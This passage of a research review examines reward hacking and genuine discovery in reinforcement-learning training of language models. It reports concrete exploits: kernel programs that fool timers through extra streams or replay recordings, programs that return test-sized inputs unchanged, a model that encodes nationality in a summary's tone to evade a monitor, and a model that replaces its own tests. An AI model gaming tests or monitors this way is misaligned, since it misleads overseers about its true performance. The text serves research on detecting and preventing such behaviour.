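Most of these filters remove suspicious successes. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead removed mainly results with middling scores from a reward model, which predicts human preferences. They had a language model write ten answers to each of 164 programming problems and compared the reward model's scores with whether the programs worked. High and low scores were more reliable than middling ones.

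They then ranked several answers to each problem by reward and tried different rules for choosing which to train on. The table shows the percentage that the trained models solved in each of two sets of programming problems.

| Answers used in training | HumanEval | LeetCode Contest |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 80.2 | 29.8 |
| Only the best | 75.8 | 16.8 |
| The best half the time, otherwise a random other answer | 82.9 | 33.0 |
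| The best or the worst, equally often | 82.4 | 30.4 |

Training on only the best answers gave the worst result. On the harder problems, the model scored barely above the 15.2% it had achieved before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training also requires bad answers for comparison.

The other two rules helped, but perhaps not only because they removed unreliable rewards. In a test on school mathematics, the researchers replaced the reward model with a program that checked the final answer. Filtering still raised the score from 82.1% to 83.8%, although there should have been few wrong rewards to remove. The unfiltered version generated only one answer per problem, so some of the gain may have come from having several answers to compare.

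This study is evidence against a general rule that high rewards are suspect. However, its "high" rewards went to the best of a few ordinary answers, scored on a scale with a fixed maximum. A reward far above anything in past training could still be an error, as in the earlier example with rare glitches, where a reward of 2 was trustworthy and a reward of 6 was not.

### Judging a surprise by its predicted effect

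A filter could also check how learning from a surprising reward would change the model. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests this in small grid worlds and on simulated robots. The systems store single steps, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, and train on them repeatedly.

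The system first learns from data without exploits and uses it to estimate how good any behaviour is. When a new reward differs clearly from the system's prediction, the filter trains two copies of the system, one with the surprising step and one without it, and scores both copies' behaviour with the current estimate. If the copy trained with the step scores lower, the filter discards the step.

In one grid world, the intended goal was to move a box up, but a cell at the bottom gave a false reward of 5. The copy that learned from this reward kept returning to the cell and moved the box down, so the filter rejected the step. In another version, the reward of 5 was where it did not interfere with moving the box up. The filter accepted this reward, and the system learned the best strategy.

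Of these experiments, this second version comes closest to testing a discovery. The reward was as surprising as the false one, but the filter kept it. A simpler filter that discarded every surprising reward also removed useful information, and in the version with the false reward it never reached the best performance.

The usual alternative is to penalise behaviour for its distance from a known safe strategy. The researchers calculated whether any strength of penalty would rank the best strategy above both the safe one and the exploit. In one of the four grid worlds, no strength did so in any of ten runs. The best strategy there differed so much from the safe one that any penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the best strategy.

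Discarding exploits worked better than punishing them in this system, unlike in the Qwen3-4B benchmark. The filter relies on how the copy behaves after learning from a suspicious step. If the stored data already contain punishments for similar steps, the copy avoids the exploit and the filter has nothing to detect.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimate of each copy's performance is wrong by at most ε, the filter never rejects a step that would improve true performance by more than 2ε. This limit on false alarms may be weak for discoveries, because the estimate comes from past experience and could be badly wrong about an unfamiliar strategy. A new method that first gives up something the system has learned to value could look like a loss, and the filter would discard it.

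The method also needs clean data at the start, and it cannot stop an exploit to which its estimate already assigns a high value. On the simulated robots, it made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the system's early prediction of the reward and ignoring the observed rewards afterwards worked equally well. This simpler method failed badly in a task where the early prediction was wrong.

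## Training experiments: rare correct solutions and limits on unfamiliar strategies

Training can give a discovery too little weight even without a filter. When only one rollout succeeds on a hard task, GRPO gives it a very large advantage, but when several succeed, an unusual solution gets no more credit than the familiar ones. Several research groups have found that training favours familiar solutions, and have tried to give unusual ones more weight.

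### Rank bias in theorem proving

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied this problem with Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a language model that could already write some Lean proofs, on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. They then tested it on 200 other theorems, counting each as solved if at least one of N attempts proved it.

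GRPO greatly increased the share of theorems the model solved when it was given between 1 and 16 attempts at each. But with hundreds of attempts, the trained model solved fewer theorems than the untrained one. Training had made the model more reliable on theorems it could already prove, but apparently less likely to find proofs it had found only occasionally before.

Rare proofs matter most when a model has many attempts. Suppose training makes every correct proof 20% more probable. If the model already proves a theorem in half of its attempts, its success rate rises to 60%, but this makes almost no difference over 512 attempts because the model was already almost certain to succeed at least once. If it proves a theorem only once in 512 attempts on average, the same 20% increase raises its chance of at least one success in 512 attempts from 63% to 70%.

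He and colleagues then ranked the attempts at each of the first 800 training problems by their probability under the untrained model, and checked which correct proofs had become more probable by the end of training. Proofs that started out more probable were more likely to gain probability, and the least probable ones almost never did. The researchers call this rank bias, and they also found it in a small artificial task with 128 possible actions.

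GRPO's formula gives equal advantages to proofs in the same group that earn equal rewards, so it doesn't favour the more probable ones. He and colleagues therefore suspect that the bias towards them is a side effect of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers.

### How ratio clipping slows improbable tokens

Part of the cause may be ratio clipping, which GRPO inherited from an older algorithm, PPO. Unlike reward clipping, it limits how far training on one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability. The ratio is the token's new probability divided by its old one. If a token has a positive advantage, the algorithm stops pushing its probability up once the ratio passes 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2.

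*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains why this limit affects improbable tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1. In the DAPO experiments, the tokens that reached the limit had an average probability below 0.2.

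DAPO raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. If training rewards a token at every update, the token's probability then needs 16 updates instead of 22 to grow from 1% to more than 50%. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.2, because loosening it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. Raising the upper limit kept the model's texts more varied. It also increased the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 36% to 38%, a gain small enough to be partly luck. All of DAPO's changes together increased the score from 30% to 50%.

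Ratio clipping can't fully explain rank bias, because it would still let a rare proof become 20% more probable, and the rarest proofs mostly didn't gain at all. But it may help explain why rare proofs gained more often when He and colleagues used each batch of rollouts for two or three passes instead of one. They think the common proofs reach the clipping limit early, so the later passes mainly affect the rare ones. Writing and checking proofs took about 120 seconds per training step, and each pass added about 70 seconds. Training became unstable with four passes.

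### A reward for unlikely proofs

He and colleagues' main remedy, the unlikeliness reward, takes a little reward away from correct proofs that the model was already likely to write:

reward = 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G, for a correct proof

G is the number of attempts in the group, and the rank counts from most to least probable. The most probable proof therefore loses about a quarter of its reward, and the least probable loses almost nothing. An incorrect proof still receives 0, however unusual it is.

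If four of sixteen attempts succeed, GRPO normally gives each successful attempt an advantage of +1.73. Suppose three of the four are the most probable attempts in the group and the fourth is the least probable. With the unlikeliness reward, the three get between +1.52 and +1.61 and the fourth gets +2.17. If only one attempt succeeds, it still gets +3.87, however probable it was.

The change can also make training penalize correct proofs. If only the least probable of sixteen attempts fails, the four most probable proofs receive less than the group's mean reward, so training makes them less likely. This may be why the variety of proofs fell at first in one of the runs and later recovered.

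The table shows how many training theorems the model proved in at least one of 32 attempts. Each theorem came up only once during training, so the model had not been trained on it before those attempts.

| Training method | Theorems proved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO with two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO with the unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| GRPO with both | 8,065 |

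The last three methods also used a stronger KL penalty. He and colleagues tested the stronger penalty alone and found that it prevented the decline in success rate with many attempts but hardly improved on the untrained model, so the other changes probably produced most of the gain. The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered the success rate with one or two attempts.

In a larger run, the model trained with both changes proved 88.8% of the test theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the model before training. DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version proved 87.5%, but scored slightly higher on a standard benchmark, at 51.2% compared with 50.6% for the model trained with both changes. Nearly all the proofs were shorter than 512 tokens, and He and colleagues leave open whether the method would help models that reason at much greater length.

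### Extra credit for uncommon strategies

The probability of a text is a poor measure of how original its method is. Two solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 may both use the quadratic formula and differ only in how many steps they write out, while a third factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, therefore use a language model as a judge to sort the eight rollouts for each problem by their general strategy. They multiply each rollout's advantage by a weight of

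1 / f^α

where f is the number of rollouts that share its strategy. The exponent α lies between 0, which leaves GRPO unchanged, and 1.

In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) propose Cue-GRPO, a variant that applies similar weights only to the correct rollouts, then rescales them to keep their average advantage the same.

For example, suppose four of eight rollouts solve the equation with the formula, one solves it by factoring, and the other three each fail in a different way. The table gives the advantages with α = 0.5, leaving out some later adjustments for Cue-GRPO.

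| Method | Each solution by formula | The solution by factoring | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Uniqueness weight | +0.39 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Cue-GRPO | +0.65 | +1.29 | −1.29 |

The uniqueness weight helps the rare solution only by reducing the credit for the common ones, while Cue-GRPO moves credit from the common solutions to the rare one. The uniqueness weight also applies to failures. If all three failures had used the same strategy, each would get −0.75 instead of −1.29. Training therefore discourages unusual methods more than common ones when they fail, which is a drawback if a promising new method needs several attempts before it works.

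Hu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, physics and medicine. They scored each model by the share of problems it solved, averaged over every number of attempts up to a maximum. On the AIME, with a maximum of 64 attempts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.1% before training, 11.6% after ordinary GRPO and 16.0% with the uniqueness weight. On mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the weighted model scored 29.1% with a maximum of 256 attempts, which was better than GRPO but the same as the untrained model.

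They also collected the methods that people had used to solve 20 AIME problems and counted how many of those methods the model found in 32 attempts. The weighted model found more than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, while the untrained model found two. The comparison did not include a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weight.

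Cue-GRPO groups solutions by 27 cues, such as the word "substitute", the phrase "Case 1" or a square-root sign, instead of using a judge. Cao and colleagues report that this added about 6% to the training time, compared with 62% for a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 problems with 64 rollouts each and tested it on 90 AIME problems. Cue-GRPO beat GRPO in all three pairs of runs, by 1.9, 2.9 and 0.6 percentage points, averaged over budgets of up to 256 attempts. In the middle pair, it solved eight problems that GRPO never solved and failed to solve four that GRPO did. A Llama model gained 1.8 points.

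Only part of this gain comes from recognising strategies. In a separate set of runs with up to 128 attempts, GRPO scored 32.6%, a version that grouped correct solutions at random scored 34.1%, and Cue-GRPO scored 36.2%, so about 40% of the improvement required no information about strategy. Cao and colleagues also reran Hu and colleagues' method with a smaller judge and less compute. It scored lower than plain GRPO on the AIME but higher than every other method on Humanity's Last Exam, so its benefit seems to depend on the setup.

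People already knew the answers to all these problems. The experiments are fairly good evidence that training can preserve more of a model's correct methods, but they did not test whether the model then finds methods that are new to people.

### Exploits also begin rare

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests whether an exploit is harmless if the model almost never produces it. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The table shows how quickly five of the rewarded words spread.

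| Secret word | Stories with the word before training | Training steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

The word "Tuesday" is unrelated to ancient forests, but it appeared in 47.7% of stories by step 100 and was still spreading. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe and that a rare one only takes longer to spread.

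That conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. All the published starting rates match whole numbers of stories out of 640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared in just one of them. Its true starting rate could be from about 0.004% to 0.9%. An exploit can also be too rare for a run to find. At 128 stories per step, 100 steps produce 12,800 stories, so an exploit that occurs once in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing, unless other training makes it more common. Real exploits are also harder to produce than a single word, though the Qwen3-4B model that learned to replace its own tests did so only 0.09% of the time at the start.

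In further runs, Prime Intellect hid a reward for using the word "silver" in a writing task with nine rules. When the model had to follow all nine rules to earn the intended reward, which it almost never did, half its texts contained "silver" by step 38. When the intended reward was the average over seven rules, the word took until step 77 to become that common. The exploit thus spread more slowly when the model could still earn more by doing the task better.

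Rare exploits spread more easily than rare proofs, likely in part because an exploit often works on every task, so training can reinforce it thousands of times. An unusual proof usually fits only one theorem, and He and colleagues' model saw each theorem only once. An exploit also receives a higher reward than legitimate attempts at the same hard task, while a rare proof receives the same reward as a common one. A discovery that works on many tasks and receives a higher reward should therefore spread as easily as an exploit.

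### Predicting an exploit before it appears

The research group EleutherAI tried to predict which exploits a model would learn while those exploits were still very rare. It used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model, and programming problems with 26 kinds of planted flaw. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning, measured how often the model went on to exploit the flaw, and multiplied this by the probability that the model would have written the same opening itself. For example, if the model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an opening, and that opening leads to an exploit 20% of the time, it adds two in ten million to the estimated probability of an exploit.

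The openings have to look natural to the model, or their probability will be far too low. The researchers therefore trained a copy of the model on exploits that contained no reasoning, then used the reasoning this copy wrote when it attempted the problems.

Early in training, the estimates were far too low. At the first measurement, the estimated rate of exploits was about 3 in a billion, while the observed rate was about 3 in 10,000. The method looked for deliberate cheating, but most early exploits seemed accidental. At one early stage, the reasoning for 35 of the 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". A monitor that searches for suspicious reasoning would probably miss exploits like these too.

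The trend in the estimates was more useful. After three measurements, it perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit later exceeded 10% of attempts from ten in which it did not. EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test, because eight of those ten cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. The models also learned by imitating examples, so the method still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning, its intended setting.

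### Why a rarity bonus needs a reliable test

A bonus for rare solutions rewards an unusual exploit in the same way as an unusual good method if both pass the same test. If the rollout that factors the equation in the earlier example had instead tampered with the scorer, Cue-GRPO would still have raised its advantage from +0.77 to +1.29. The bonus would then help the exploit spread while it was still rare, when the trainer has the best chance of stopping it.

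He and colleagues could use such a bonus fairly safely because Lean checks every step of a proof. But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Most of their theorems were machine translations of ordinary mathematics problems, and a proof of a wrongly translated theorem would still earn the full reward.

The mathematics experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues used a weaker test that compares the final answer with a stored one. A rollout can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and such mistakes may well look like rare strategies. Cue-GRPO limits this risk by removing the bonus from some solutions that are alone in their group, but it may also remove the bonus from a real discovery.

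With graded scores, GRPO may reward an incorrect answer. Suppose a judge gives fifteen answers −2 and one answer −1, where any negative score means the answer is wrong. The answer with −1 gets the full advantage of +3.87 because it is the best in its group. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by comparing each score with the group's mean or a minimum score for correctness, whichever is higher. If the minimum is 0, the answer with −1 gets a negative advantage. In their experiments, models trained this way on programming did better on mathematics than models trained with GRPO, and those trained this way on mathematics did better on programming.

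A trainer with a weak scorer could still use rarity to decide which successes to check, and give the bonus only to those that pass.

### MONA: rewarding foresight instead of results

If a trainer has no test that can catch the exploits, one alternative is to train the model only on strategies that people can understand in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a method of this kind at Google DeepMind. Its name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it applies to tasks with several steps:

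1. The model takes an action, such as writing tests for a program.
2. An overseer, which may be a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens afterwards.
3. Training reinforces the action according to its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, and ignores all later rewards.
4. The model takes its next action, and the process repeats.

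Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Suppose a model first writes tests and then writes a program that must pass them. Easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1.0 for being correct, but the program then earns 1.0 on the easy tests and only 0.6 on the thorough ones. The total is 2.0 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so under ordinary training the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the first step is trained only on its own reward, which is 1.0 either way, so the model has no incentive to make the tests easy. If the overseer also values thoroughness, the model learns to write thorough tests.

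MONA therefore protects against exploits that need several steps, even if nobody can recognise them, but not against those that fit into a single step, such as a program that stores the expected test results.

### The three MONA experiments

The first experiment resembled this example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for simple Python problems and then the programs. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write trivial tests. It received a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, it received less reward, but its programs worked better. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method, using the same rewards for both.

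In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or refused the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way rarely triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

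The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid world where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and push two boxes into the hole for a double reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

### What MONA costs in discoveries

Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA will "almost by definition" earn less observed reward than ordinary training, because it does not maximise total reward. In the programming experiment, the lower reward was an improvement, since the extra reward from ordinary training was false. But they also write that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA, because the move's foresight surprised human experts. The move looked like a blunder at first, so an overseer would probably have given it little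 approval. Ignoring the final result would have brought no benefit in Go, because that result is a perfect measure of success.

MONA thus has a premium in Anscombe's sense, because even when every reward is accurate, the model fails to learn good long-term strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for systems that are much more capable than those of 2025 and that might find strategies nobody can evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose exploits they considered easy enough to detect and correct.

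Training can still reinforce a new strategy if the overseer sees why it should work. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model could explain an action before the overseer scores it. They also argue that judging a plan is easier than devising one, so an overseer can approve plans that it would never have thought of. This argument is reasonable for discoveries with a short explanation, such as an algebraic identity that speeds up a program, but weaker for a move whose value depends on a long search through possible games. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations also create a new risk, because training then rewards whatever persuades the overseer.

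Letting the overseer see the results as well can bring the exploits back. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and its success determined the approval for the summary. The model again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, and the copy responded to the tone. A more capable forecaster might cause similar trouble. If people in a prediction market noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

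Training can also combine the two approaches by counting real rewards for a limited number of steps and using approval for the rest. In Camera Dropbox, counting rewards over more steps made the exploit more likely, but the agent needed those extra steps to perform well when the approval was inaccurate. The trainer can rely less on observed results when the overseer has better foresight.

### MONA with a learned overseer

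The Camera Dropbox experiment used an ideal overseer, calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) repackaged the published code and replaced this overseer with one that learned from examples.

| Method | Exploited the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with the ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
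| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, so they confirm its published result but do not independently repeat the training. The third row comes from a new run of only 1,536 steps, while the original runs had about a million. Most of the new settings had just one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to exploit anything, so the absence of exploits is weak evidence that the learned overseer is safe.

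The learned overseer also requires somebody to recognise the exploit before training starts, because it combines a classifier that predicts intended behaviour with one that predicts the exploit. Avoiding that requirement is one of MONA's main attractions.

### Limits on distance and direction

A KL penalty also keeps the model close to its starting version, which discourages unfamiliar strategies whether or not they are exploits. If one rarely used method earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the odds of using that method under the best penalized model are e^(1/β) times the starting odds, where β is the strength of the penalty. The table shows how common the method becomes.

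| Starting share of attempts | Weaker penalty (β = 0.1) | Stronger penalty (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 69% | 1.5% |

The stronger KL penalty hardly affects a method that was already common but almost eliminates the gain for a rare one, whether that method is an exploit or a discovery. The penalty can also fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed. In one of the grid-world tasks of Opryshko and colleagues, no penalty strength both blocked the exploit and allowed the best strategy. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. Dropping it is easier to justify when the reward comes from checking a known answer, as it did in *DAPO*, than when it comes from a scorer the model can fool.

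A trainer could instead limit the direction of the model's changes. The trainer would first calculate how the model's weights change when it learns from rollouts that people have checked, then keep only the part of each new update that points the same way. If an update has 3 units in this trusted direction and 4 units at right angles to it, this projection keeps the 3 and discards the 4. The model could then change a lot, but only by getting better at things that the checked rollouts already teach.

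Such a limit would weaken a discovery that requires a new skill as much as an exploit that requires a new kind of behaviour. It could also let through an exploit that uses familiar skills, such as a program that recognises its test inputs. But once a discovery passes a check, the trainer can add it to the trusted rollouts so that later updates can build on it.

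## Working systems: GPU kernels and frontier model training

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, or GPU, which carries out thousands of calculations at once. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run, so several teams have trained language models to write them. A kernel's speed is easy to measure, and a person can usually find out why it was fast by reading its code. Kernels therefore offer some of the best evidence about exploits and discoveries in working systems.

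Much of this work uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford researchers. Each task comes with a reference program in PyTorch, a standard AI library, and the model must write a faster program that gives the same output.

### A false 18-fold speedup and a genuine 64-fold one

Li and colleagues trained CUDA-L1 on these tasks with a version of GRPO. The reward was each program's speedup over the reference program.

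A GPU can work on several queues of instructions, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench's timer measured only the main stream. Some of the model's programs moved their calculation to another stream, so the timer stopped while the GPU was still working. Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 programs exploited this flaw, which produced an overall speedup of about 18x.

That figure is an average over the whole benchmark, so some programs must have scored much higher. Li and colleagues later reported a figure of 3.12 for the whole benchmark. If the other 168 programs had averaged 3.12, the 82 would have averaged nearly 50.

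CUDA-L1 also found a genuine 64-fold speedup. The task was to multiply a matrix with 4,096 rows by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference program builds the full diagonal matrix and does a standard matrix multiplication, in which nearly every step multiplies by zero. CUDA-L1's program multiplies each row of the other matrix by one number from the diagonal, which gives the same answer for any input. A cutoff low enough to flag most of the false speedups would also have flagged this genuine one.

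The model found other exploits too. Some programs made the problem smaller, for example by processing fewer inputs. Others stored a result under the memory address of its input and returned it when a new input had the same address. The stored result was wrong for the new input, but it occasionally passed because the correctness test allowed small differences.

### Why the reported average fell from 17.7 to 3.12

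In an early abstract, Li and colleagues reported an average speedup of 17.7× and a peak of 449×. In the later paper, they reported an average of 3.12×, a median of 1.42× and a peak of 120×.

The timing flaw probably explains most of the fall, since the early average almost equals the 18 that Li and colleagues attribute to it. In an online discussion of the paper, a user reported that testers had found timings taken without proper synchronisation between streams. The CUDA-L1 team replied that it had fixed the problem. The user also complained of slow reference programs and of speedups that came from switching on features PyTorch already had. After correcting for these faults on five randomly chosen tasks, the user found speedups below 1.5.

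The corrected average still depends on a few extreme results. The speedup of 120 comes from a task whose last steps replace every positive number with 0 and then every negative number with 0, so the output is always zero. CUDA-L1's program skips the calculation and returns zeros. Li and colleagues present this as an impressive discovery. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) exclude three tasks of this kind as badly designed, including this one and another on which CUDA-L1 got a speedup of 31. Without those two tasks, its average falls from 3.12 to about 2.5.

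The program that returns zeros is hard to classify. Its answer is correct for every input, unlike a memorised list of test answers. But skipping the calculation makes it only 29 times faster, and most of the remaining speedup comes from preparing a block of zeros before the timer starts. CUDA-L1 instructed the model not to reuse earlier results, and storing the whole answer in advance arguably breaks that rule.

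Some evaluators remove such tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, left out 43 KernelBench tasks, some because their output was constant. The Stanford researchers repaired tasks where they could, and kept some with redundant steps because real software has them too. A model can learn to spot redundant steps only if some of its tasks contain them.

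### CUDA-L1's defences

Li and colleagues repaired the timer by making it wait for every stream, and added further defences.

The first group of defences deals with noisy measurements. Each program has a GPU to itself and takes turns running with the reference program, in random order, for 30 minutes. The trainer divides the results into seven groups and uses the median of the group averages as the reward. If the variance between those averages exceeds 0.005, the trainer discards the measurement.

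Taken literally, this limit is much stricter for large speedups. It allows a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is 5% of a 1.4-fold speedup but only 0.1% of a 64-fold speedup. The program with the 64-fold speedup evidently passed, perhaps because each average covers thousands of runs.

If a speedup is above 3x, or more than twice the previous best, a second GPU of the same type measures the program again. The trainer accepts the result only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%. This is a good check for random hardware disturbances, which are unlikely to repeat, but it could not have caught the original timing exploit, which works equally well on any GPU with the same timer.

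When the reward jumps, the language model DeepSeek-R1 reads the program and judges whether it is an exploit. Li and colleagues report that it identifies exploits over 60% of the time. They also keep a database of known exploits and show DeepSeek-R1 the three most similar to the new program. In a blog post, they add that the database contains more than 500 patterns and improves detection accuracy by 25%.

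The 60% figure doesn't measure how many legitimate programs DeepSeek-R1 flags. Comparing each program only with exploits may also make an unfamiliar method look worse than it is. Showing DeepSeek-R1 similar legitimate programs as well would make the comparison fairer.

The last defence is clipping, in which the trainer subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation and caps the result at 1.5. This keeps training from favouring any single high-scoring solution too strongly, "whether legitimate or not". Li and colleagues justify the number by saying that a speedup of 1.5 is already significant, but the cap is measured in standard deviations above the mean. If the mean speedup were 1.4 and the standard deviation 0.5, the cap would correspond to a speedup of 2.15.

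CUDA-L1 then normalises the capped rewards again within each group. After that, a lone success gets the same advantage whatever its size, so clipping has no effect on it. Clipping matters when several programs do well. Suppose that, with the same mean and standard deviation, fourteen of sixteen programs have a speedup of 1.4, one has 3 and one has 64. The table shows their advantages.

| | Each speedup of 1.4 | Speedup of 3 | Speedup of 64 |
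|---|---|---|---|
| Without clipping | −0.27 | −0.16 | +3.87 |
| With clipping | −0.38 | +2.65 | +2.65 |

Without clipping, the 64-fold speedup raises the group's average so much that training discourages the program with a threefold speedup. Clipping prevents this, which helps if the 64-fold speedup is false, although training still rewards the exploit. But if the 64-fold speedup is genuine, clipping makes training favor it no more than the threefold one.

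CUDA-L1 also learns from discoveries through its prompts. It stores successful programs with their speedups and shows the model two of them in each later prompt, choosing high scorers more often. A discovery can therefore influence later programs even if clipping weakens its direct effect on the model, and so can an exploit that gets past the checks.

### Physical limits and fixed cutoffs

A trainer can also ask whether a speed is physically possible. The Stanford researchers work through the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100 GPU using 16-bit numbers.

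- **Calculation:** each of the 4,096² numbers in the result takes about 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, or 2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations in all. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so this takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- **Memory:** reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes a second, this takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.

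The GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the minimum runtime is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds. The Stanford researchers conclude that something is wrong if a program seems to finish sooner. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes a live kernel competition where such a test would have been useful, because exploits with physically impossible scores got past the verifier.

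KernelBench's software also has a fixed cutoff. If a program is more than ten times as fast as the reference, the software adds a warning but still records the program as correct. Users can change the cutoff or turn it off. Comments in the code describe the cutoff as a substitute until the software can estimate the physical limit for each task. KernelBench's guide, *Evaluation*, is stricter and calls any speedup above 2x highly unlikely.

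A fixed cutoff does not account for how good the reference program is. If the reference for the matrix product takes 0.2 milliseconds and a new program appears to take 0.1, the speedup is only 2, so there is no warning, although the result is impossible under the limit. If a poor reference takes 10 milliseconds and a good program takes 0.5, the speedup is 20, which triggers the warning although the result is well within the limit. The tenfold warning would also have flagged all ten of CUDA-L1's largest speedups, including the one for the diagonal matrix.

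### How algebra can beat the calculated limit

The physical limit applies only if the new program does the same operations as the reference. The matrices in CUDA-L1's diagonal task are also 4,096 by 4,096, so the reference program again needs 137 billion operations. Multiplying each row by one number gives the same result with only 4,096², or about 17 million, operations.

The GPU must still read one full matrix and write another, which moves about 64 megabytes and takes at least 0.02 milliseconds on the same H100 with the same number format. A legitimate program could therefore be about seven times faster than the supposed limit of 0.138 milliseconds.

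Even for two full matrices, the operation count is not a true minimum. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply matrices using seven half-size multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method once would lower the calculated limit to about 0.12 milliseconds. The memory limit is more reliable because a program normally has to read its input, but a program that always returns zeros can run faster than that limit too.

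In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) automatically calculate limits for 235 kernel tasks on a newer NVIDIA GPU. They acknowledge that their method considers only the size of the data, so it can miss algebraic simplifications that depend on the values. When a program beats its limit, they inspect both the program and the limit. Checking both before accepting a surprising success is sensible, because either an exploit or a mistaken limit could explain it.

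They also replace the speedup with a score between 0 and 1:

score = (baseline time − limit) / [(program's time − limit) + (baseline time − limit)]

If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a program that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A timing error can no longer produce an enormous reward, but a discovery that beats a mistaken limit also gets no extra credit until somebody corrects the limit.

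### Repairing the test or banning the method

Li and colleagues fixed the stream exploit by repairing the timer, so programs can still use streams legitimately. Lin and colleagues banned multiple streams. They had seen subtler exploits, including a program that recorded its work for the GPU to replay. The first run calculated the right answer and passed the correctness test, but the recording did not include the calculation, so the timed replays did nothing.

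Lin and colleagues accept that the ban excludes some legitimate programs, but argue that large calculations gain little from extra streams. The ban still wrongly rejects every discovery that depends on them.

Zhang and colleagues improved the correctness test instead. One KernelBench task is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs lay between 0 and 1, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned inputs of the exact test size unchanged, with a measured 374-fold speedup. The program calculated ReLU properly for inputs of any other size.

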